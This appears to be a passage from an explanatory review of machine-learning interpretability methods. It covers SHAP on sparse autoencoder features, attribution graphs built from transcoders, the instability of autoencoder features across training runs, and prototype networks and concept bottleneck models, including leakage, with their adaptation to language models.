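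In a further test on 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed used each review's scores separately and set features to zero instead of increasing them. Among active features, the correlation for direction for the linear probe rose from −0.311 with averaged scores to 0.144 with separate scores, which is still weak. The separate scores were no better for importance.

Part of the mismatch may come from the probes. SHAP explained what a probe used to recognise positive reviews, while steering measured what the language model used to choose its next word. The researchers chose this comparison because they wanted to explain the language model, but even a perfect explanation of a probe could fail the test.

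The researchers also edited 100 sentences so that they knew the source of each change. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they removed the word that expressed the opinion, it did so only 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion affects many features, changing each too little to detect.

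All these results come from one layer of one small model on one task. They are also sensitive to the choice of features. When the researchers drew ten random samples of 20 features each, none of the correlations remained significant after correction.

### Matching the calculation to the question

The simplest way for the retailer to test whether the answer "14 days" depends on a particular passage is to delete that passage. Shapley values are useful when another passage also gives the refund period, because they give credit to both. The retailer can confirm the result by deleting both passages together.

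Trinh and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes contributive attribution, which measures a source's effect on the output, from corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports the output. A reader can check whether a passage supports the answer by reading it, even if the model never used it. A Shapley value based on deletion measures contribution, and a misleading passage can also make an answer more likely, so the value doesn't establish that the passage is true or that it supports what the model wrote.

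People may still read the scores this way, since even data scientists often misunderstood SHAP in the study by Kaur and colleagues. Naudot and colleagues leave to future work how their design choices affect users. A tool could make misunderstanding less likely by showing what it removed and what it measured, for example "without this passage, the probability of this answer falls from 60% to 6%".

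Removal also doesn't show whether the assistant would follow a change in policy. To find out, the retailer can replace "14" with "30" in every passage that gives the refund period and ask again. If the assistant still answers "14 days", it is probably relying on something it learned in training.

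## Replacing a model's internals with a simpler copy

Editing a prompt shows which parts of the text an answer depends on, but not how the model computes the answer. To study that computation, researchers train a simpler copy of the model's internal parts and examine the copy. The copy is a surrogate, like the rule list that imitated the retailer's network, but it imitates the intermediate calculations as well as the outputs. This is still post-hoc explanation, but researchers can test the copied mechanism by changing the original's hidden states and checking whether the effects match the copy's predictions.

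### Rewriting a hidden state as a few features

The single units of a language model, its neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a pattern spread over many numbers. The sparse autoencoder, which Xie and Al-Moubayed used to obtain the features they scored with SHAP, tries to recover these directions. It approximates a hidden state *x* as

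*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a learned direction, and each *z* is the activation of that feature, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty λ times the sum of the activations.

The penalty favours descriptions with few features over exact ones. Suppose a hidden state is (3.1, 4.0) and λ is 0.1. One feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5 gives (3.0, 4.0), for a loss of 0.01 (squared error) + 0.50 (penalty) = 0.51. Two features along the axes reproduce the state exactly, but their activations add up to 7.1, so the loss is higher, at 0.71.

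In real models, the number of features is much larger. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of values in the hidden state. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common. Training doesn't use these labels or reward features for making sense to people.

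### Copying what a layer does

A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state but not how the model computed it. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input, so it can replace that part of the network.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, extended this idea with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. This shortens explanations, because models often carry the same information through many layers. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer transcoder had "Copenhagen" features only in layer 1.

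The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the original model's feed-forward layers but keeps its attention. The team built replacement models for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million.

### From the copy to an attribution graph

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues adapt the replacement model to a single prompt:

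1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and the numbers it divides by in layer normalization. Hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace the feed-forward parts with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the original's output minus the copy's.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output logits.
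5. Remove the parts with little influence, and group features that play similar roles.

The result is an attribution graph, in which a feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times a weight that is constant for this prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and an error term contributes 0.6, the input to "say Austin" is 5.6. The contributions always sum to the later feature's input because the fixed quantities make everything between two features linear.

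The error terms also make the adapted copy's output on the given prompt identical to the original's, however bad the transcoder is, so this match is not evidence that the explanation is right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because another prompt has different errors.

### Measuring how close the copy is

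More informative tests remove the error terms or change something inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues report these results for their largest transcoders:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error for feed-forward outputs (0% is an exact copy) | 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Haiku |
| Replacement model's most likely next token is the same as the original's | About 50% of prompts (18-layer model) |
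| Rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of switching it off on later features | 0.72, over 20 prompts |
| Similarity in direction between the copy's and the original's response to a change, one layer later (1 is identical) | About 0.8 (18-layer model) |

The 50% figure comes from a hard test, which used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out obvious continuations. The replacement model also runs without error terms, so mistakes in one layer carry into the next. If each of 17 layers independently had a 96% chance of being accurate enough, all 17 would be accurate enough only half the time. The similarity of 0.8 also falls as the effects of a change pass through more layers, and the replacement model can get the size of an effect badly wrong even when the direction is about right.

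Another common test is to replace a hidden state with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much the loss rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The test shows how much useful information the reconstruction has lost, but not whether its features match the steps of the original computation.

Since 2025, more people have been able to use and test the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open-weight models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the manual work of grouping and labelling features. Training the transcoders still takes a lot of computation. Ameisen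 and colleagues estimate that training one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor.

### What the graph leaves out

Rudin objected to surrogates because, if some of their explanations are wrong, a user can't tell whether hers is one of them. An attribution graph partly meets this objection because it shows the size of the error for each prompt. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, nearly everything above the scrambled words in the graph was error terms. The graph couldn't explain the refusal, but a reader could see from the error terms that it had failed.

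However, an error term can't be interpreted, and it has no inputs in the graph. In the Austin example, the 0.6 might come from a memorised sentence about Texas or from several small effects that the transcoder missed. Removing minor parts to make a graph readable leaves out more of the computation. For a prompt about a made-up acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. The default version, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

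Other gaps don't appear as errors. Because the method fixes the attention weights, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. When Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking text after the letter B, but left out the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Deep SHAP has the same problem if programmers treat attention weights as constants. The graph also shows only active features by default, although an answer can depend on a feature being suppressed. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features, which helps explain why Haiku sometimes makes up an answer.

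Even a copy with no error might compute its results differently from the original. For example, ordinary transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the simpler cross-layer graph does not show this. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test with experiments. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published cases from the successes. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short, simple prompts.

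### Changing the original model

The best evidence that the copies are faithful comes from experiments on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that Haiku identifies the state before the capital, as the graph shows, though the graph also includes a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

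They also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

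An experiment on arithmetic gave less consistent results. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by separately estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

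Some of these checks are bound to succeed. With attention fixed, switching off the "Texas" feature in the made-up example has to lower the input to "say Austin" by 2, because the researchers calculated the graph from the same weights. The real tests are the effects further along the chain, especially on the model's answer. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, but they often had to push features to negative values because switching them off didn't change the answer enough. They also typically reported the layers where an intervention had the largest effect.

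### Whether the features belong to the model

If the features were the model's own units of computation, training the autoencoder again should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting parameters. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of each autoencoder's 131,000 features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,000 features were shared, and about 35% appeared in only one of nine runs. Many of the unshared features were easy to describe, so a sensible label doesn't show that another run would find the same feature.

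Earlier studies had found features to be more stable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training robust to a change of seed, and other studies found that over 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that the GPT-2 studies used smaller autoencoders and an older design, and that this design was also more stable in their own tests. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of hidden states, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

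Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to fragments of words. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the hidden states each time. The researchers also pooled the runs and kept the features that recurred most, which produced a more stable autoencoder that reconstructed hidden states almost as well. These results make the instability less worrying for the main features, but GPT-2 is a small model, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger autoencoders.

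Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell learned features from random ones. They first created artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most frequent. On Gemma-2-2B, they then compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay near random starting points:

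| Test | Trained | Near-random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from its best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near-random" overstates how random the directions were, because they could move until their cosine similarity to the starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.6. With completely frozen directions, the reconstructed share fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, though these autoencoders still recognised concepts about as well as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". Guide Labs objects more generally that a feature can help reconstruct a hidden state without being a causal unit of the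 computation, and trains named concepts into its model instead.

The editing result is also relevant to Anthropic's interventions because it shows that an edit can succeed without well-learned features. In the editing test, the researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French, and a training procedure selects which features to swap. With tens of thousands to choose from, the procedure may find a combination that works even if the individual features mean little. Lindsey and colleagues had less freedom because they chose their "Texas" and "California" features by label before measuring the effects. Repeating their swap with a partly random transcoder would show how much the learned features contribute. Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines can be applied to transcoders, but they haven't run that experiment.

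## Interpretable image classifiers

Two interpretable designs for classifying photographs build the explanation into the network, whereas sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs explain a network after training. Both designs later inspired versions for text. A prototype network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, such as "red wing", and uses those predictions to choose a label.

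In both designs, people can follow only the last steps of the decision. The earlier steps, where a large network turns pixels into numbers, are as opaque as any black box. Tests of both designs have found that these numbers don't always represent what the accompanying pictures or names suggest.

### How a prototype network classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. The team, which included Rudin, tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

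1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each of the 49 vectors represents one patch of the image.
2. The program measures the distance *d* from each patch vector to each prototype, a learned vector of the same length. Every species has 10 prototypes, so there are 2,000 in total.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)], where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the most similar patch.
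4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up, which gives one logit per species.

Suppose there are only two species with two prototypes each, ε is 0.0001, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. A photograph of a clay-colored sparrow might produce these scores:

| Prototype | Squared distance to nearest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
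| Clay-colored sparrow, head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The totals are 7.65 for the clay-colored sparrow and 2.71 for Brewer's sparrow, so the clay-colored sparrow is about 140 times as probable after the softmax. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.95 against a prototype of its own species and 1.45 against a Brewer's sparrow prototype.

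The logit is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights, so these weighted scores account for all of it. Unlike SHAP scores, they don't depend on a baseline.

### Tying a prototype to a photograph

A prototype begins as a list of numbers that may not correspond to any photograph. Training connects it to one in three stages.

The first stage trains the convolutional network and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong answers, training images with no patch close to a prototype of their own species, and patches close to prototypes of other species. The final-layer weights stay fixed in this stage, at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for all others.

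In the second stage, projection, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species. If a prototype is (0.50, 0.20) and the nearest patch vector is (0.52, 0.19), the prototype becomes (0.52, 0.19). The prototype is then exactly the network's description of part of a real photograph, and the program can show people that part. An earlier design needed a second network to draw its prototypes, and the drawings weren't realistic when researchers trained it on natural photographs. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change predictions that were correct by a large enough margin.

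In the third stage, the program adjusts only the final weights. It pushes the weights that connect a prototype to other species towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

The program shows where a prototype matches by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest-scoring pixels. A user then sees the boxed part of the new bird, the boxed part of a training bird, and their similarity score.

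### Concept bottlenecks and corrections

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older two-stage design that more accurate neural networks had displaced. One network predicts a value for each named concept, and a smaller model predicts the label from those values alone. The training data must therefore include concept values as well as labels. For birds, the researchers used 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. For X-rays of arthritic knees, they used ten features that radiologists already grade, such as bone spurs.

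There are also two losses, one for errors in the concepts and one for errors in the label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- **Independent:** train the two stages separately, with the true concept values as input to the label stage.
- **Sequential:** train the concept stage first, then train the label stage on its predictions.
- **Joint:** train both stages together to minimise the label loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses. With λ at zero, nothing ties the values to their names and the model is an ordinary black box.

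The design also lets users correct the model's concept predictions. Suppose a model scores the red-winged blackbird as 3 × "red wing" + 1 × "black body", and Brewer's blackbird as 2 × "black body". In a poorly lit photograph, it predicts 0.1 for "red wing" and 1 for "black body". The scores are 1.3 and 2, so it classifies the bird as a Brewer's blackbird. If a birdwatcher who can see the red patch changes "red wing" to 1, the scores become 4 and 2, and the answer changes to the red-winged blackbird.

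Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the knee X-rays, which the model graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped substantially with birds, though Koh and colleagues call those results optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify a concept. Independently trained models gained the most, since their label stage had learned from true values. In one joint model with a very low λ, corrections made the error slightly worse because the predicted values did not match the named concepts well.

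### Accuracy against black boxes

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing convolutional networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. All of them classified photographs that had been cropped to the bird:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
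| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the black boxes with the two weakest networks and up to 3.5 points less accurate with the others. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best results of the time, but the explanation then has up to 30 prototypes per species instead of 10. On photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3 points of the black boxes'.

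The concept bottlenecks did slightly better than a black box on knees and worse on birds:

| Model | Error in knee grade | Bird species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 82.5% |

Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of scenery during training and another during testing. The black box misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background than a species is.

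Although these results are old, most of the evidence still comes from the same bird collection. According to *OPAL* (2026), later prototype networks mostly tried to reduce redundancy, for example by merging similar prototypes or arranging them in a tree. *ProtoQuant* (2026) applies prototypes to general image collections as well as specialised ones. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) still calls the bird collection the standard visual benchmark for concept bottlenecks. In its tests, a joint bottleneck identified 72.6% of the birds, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a visible score, identified 76.9%. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its design roughly matched a black box in most cases on other data, including news articles. Good results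 on two hundred kinds of bird don't establish that either design would match a black box on a broad collection such as ImageNet.

### The feature extractor stays opaque

ProtoPNet uses convolutional networks with up to 161 layers, pretrained on ImageNet. A user can check that 4.61 and 3.04 add up to 7.65, but can't follow how those layers placed the bird's head close to the prototype. In a concept bottleneck model, the user can see how much "red wing" adds to a species' score, but not how the network computed its value for "red wing".

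Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsically interpretable if the model computes its output through readable components, so that changing them changes the output. Both designs meet this condition in their standard form, but it ensures only what Guide Labs calls causal faithfulness, and a component's label can still be wrong.

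### Whether similar vectors look similar

A prototype explanation makes sense to a person only if patches that are close together in the network's latent space also look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that patches close together in that space can look different, and that patches that look alike can be far apart in it.

They first altered images of correctly classified birds to move one prototype's best match, changing pixels by at most 3% of the brightness range, too little for people to notice. Afterward, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher score than the real head had received. The network still named the right species, so a user could not have told from its answer that the explanation had become absurd.

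The second experiment was more realistic than the first, whose carefully chosen noise is unlikely to occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 alone. They then showed the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores fell sharply without the compression, and accuracy fell too. The network had learned to use traces of compression, while its explanations pointed to heads and wings. The chest X-ray network that used the word "portable" had a similar fault, and doctors would find an odd match harder to spot on a scan than on a bird. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

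Even a correct match can be ambiguous, because a box around a blue wing doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the texture produced the score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, so part of this interpretable model needs a post-hoc explanation. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the design to illustrate each prototype with several patches, with comparable accuracy. If all the patches are the same shade of blue but show different parts of the bird, colour is probably the reason for the match. *OPAL* describes a later network, LucidPPN, which tries to separate colour from shape but depends on another model to find the parts of the bird.

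### Whether the box shows what mattered

The box can also be in the wrong place. Each vector in the 7 × 7 grid has a position, but after many layers of filters it may depend on pixels far from that position. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested how much this matters:

1. Find the prototype with the highest score for a photograph, and draw its box.
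2. Change only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that lower the prototype's score most.
3. Measure how much the score falls, how far the box moves, how many prototypes of other species now score higher, and how much accuracy drops.

In one example, step 2 lowered the score by 75%. It would have had no effect if the score depended only on the pixels in the box. Among four prototype designs, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the box. TesNet, which measures similarity differently, was the least vulnerable. Like the stomach experiment, this test is a search for the worst possible change, so it shows that the surroundings can affect the score but not how much they do in an ordinary photograph.

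Sacha and colleagues also proposed a repair. During training, the program runs each photograph twice, once in full and once with everything outside a prototype's box blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two score maps. It also covers random rectangles in some training images. Together, the two changes made the explanations of all four designs more stable, though the second run added about 40% to the training time. The penalty trains the network to ignore the surroundings but doesn't guarantee that it will.

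### Leakage

The concept values in a concept bottleneck can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to tell odd digits from even ones. But the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The model was right 69% of the time, while someone who knew only the true values would have had to guess and would have been right half the time.

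The extra information came from the exact size of the predictions. Suppose the network gives "is a 4" a value of 0.08 for most 9s and 0.01 for most 2s. Both values mean "almost certainly not a 4", but the label stage can learn that 0.08 suggests an odd digit and 0.01 an even one. A user would wrongly conclude that being a 4 has something to do with the answer.

Mahinpei and colleagues had trained this model sequentially, so leakage doesn't require the label to influence the concepts during training. The results were more striking for a jointly trained model on artificial data, which had to decide whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive but had concepts for only two of them. It ranked positive cases above negative ones 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a network that received the true values of the two concepts. The model's two concept values must therefore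 have carried information about the missing quantity. Neither adding an unnamed third value for the model to use freely nor forcing the values to be uncorrelated prevented this leakage.

Rounding every value to yes or no, an obvious fix, lowered accuracy to about 50% in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) on artificial data where the concepts were useless, as it should have. But eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough to identify each of 200 bird species, so a model with 112 concepts can still encode the species in its answers. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about an image.

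### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the bird

The bird labels encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even when its wings are out of view. Their models predicted these labels with about 97% accuracy. But Saralajew and colleagues found that the labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Annotators make mistakes, but a model that predicted only the visible concepts would score close to 82%. To reach 97%, a model has to recognise the species and infer the concepts from it, although it was designed to infer the species from the concepts.

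Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts alone can identify a species. Classifiers that received only the annotators' records for each photograph were right at most 37.5% of the time, compared with over 70% for typical concept bottlenecks. The researchers don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, because the records are noisy and their yes-or-no labels leave out how strongly a feature appears in an image. But the difference is large enough to raise the question of where concept bottlenecks get the rest of their accuracy.

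In the concept embedding model, part of the extra information bypasses the visible concept scores. When Saralajew and colleagues trained this model on the labels for individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of the birds. A classifier that used only its visible scores identified 52.2%, but with the hidden vectors the classifier reached 68.6%. The ordinary joint bottleneck identified 58.2%, and a classifier that used only its scores identified nearly as many, 57.2%, so in that model the extra information was in the concept scores.

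To find out how it got there, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained the models on the species-wide concept labels, without the species as a target, and then predicted the species from the scores:

| Area each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
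| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information therefore came from outside the small area where a feature such as beak colour is visible. However, the smaller areas also required a different network, which may account for part of the change. When the researchers added joint training to the 33-pixel model, species accuracy rose to 55% and concept accuracy fell to 71%.

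Limiting the size of the area a model can use doesn't ensure that it uses the right area. For head concepts, the 33-pixel model's strongest response was near the head 80% of the time, but for body concepts it was near the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts, because the head reveals the species and the species determines every label. Training on labels for individual photographs made the results more even, with 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but the figures for tails and legs were below 10%.

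A more direct test is to blur the part of the bird that the concept describes. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user looking at the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction.

Earlier studies suggested the same thing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could predict a concept about a bird's bill without needing the bill to be visible. The randomization tests showed that saliency maps can mislead, so the blurring experiment is stronger evidence.

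These findings also weaken the case for user corrections. If a model has learned to treat "curved beak" as a sign of the species, a birdwatcher who changes that value after looking at the beak gives the label stage information about the species when she means only to describe the beak. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections, and the corrections simulated by Koh and colleagues improved accuracy. But most of the corrected values for birds came from the same species-wide labels, so they could have improved accuracy by revealing the species.

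### Repairs for concept bottlenecks

Recent methods try to limit the information that concept values can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information during training, and accuracy on birds rose steadily as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty for leakage to existing designs. In one design, this reduced leakage by up to 97% and preserved or improved accuracy. In another, it reduced leakage by 74% and 46% on two datasets but lowered accuracy by about 2%, and the concepts became slightly less accurate on one of the datasets. *SL-CBM* (2026) instead addresses location by giving each concept its own map of the image, trained to highlight the evidence for that concept.

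A low leakage score can be misleading, because a model can score low when its predictions don't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and a design called ECBM 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

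Removing all leakage may not be desirable either. Saralajew and colleagues agree with earlier work by Espinosa Zarlenga that a model may need extra information to be accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid models that give this information a separate, unnamed channel, so that it is less likely to leak into the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that the unnamed channel may also contain information about a concept that the user has just corrected.

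## Designs for interpretable language models

A bird classifier chooses once per photograph from a fixed list of species that differ in visible parts such as wings and beaks, whereas a language model writes a long answer by choosing thousands of tokens, each from around 100,000 candidates, and adding them to the text one at a time. There is no agreed list of the concepts behind those choices. Researchers have still adapted both image designs to text, and have tried others. In most of the resulting models, people can interpret the last step of the computation but not the large network before it. One design lets them trace a computation from input to output, but so far only in small models doing simple tasks.

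### What changes when the output is text

A prototype network for images has a separate weight for each pair of prototype and class. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, it has 400,000 of these weights. With 16,384 prototypes and the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary, it would need 823 million. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each prototype the same form as a hidden state, so that the model's existing output table can turn it into logits. In the paper's largest model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, the prototypes add only 26 million.

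ProtoPNet can replace a prototype with a patch from a single photograph because a photograph of a sparrow, for instance, has one correct label. A text usually has several reasonable next words, though only one is recorded. For example, a model that Ley and colleagues trained on children's stories gives high probability to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" after "it can be fixed with a little". A prototype copied from one training sentence would represent only the word that happened to follow, so Ley and colleagues skip the projection step and treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster of similar contexts.

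Concept bottlenecks are harder to design for text than for images. A set of 112 concepts covered most of what mattered for classifying birds, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that no suitable concept library existed for text at the scale of modern training data, so Guide Labs built one with over 33,000 concepts for Steerling-8B. Even a long list leaves out much of what a sentence needs, including grammar, names and punctuation. Designers of bottlenecks for text generation therefore usually add a channel with no named concepts, which carries the same risks as it did in image models.

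### Whether an accurate simple model is likely to exist

Ley and colleagues apply Rudin's Rashomon argument to language by looking for a readable model among those with a similar loss. In one experiment, they trained versions of a 124-million-parameter model on simple stories and varied how strongly training pulled the prototypes towards real contexts. Increasing the pull from zero to the standard setting raised the loss only from 1.244 to 1.251, while the prototypes' closeness to real contexts rose from 0.18 to 0.99 on a measure with a maximum of 1.

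This is good evidence that training leaves some freedom in how a network organises its last layer. But every model in the comparison has well over 100 million parameters, so the more readable network is the same size as before and still isn't simple.

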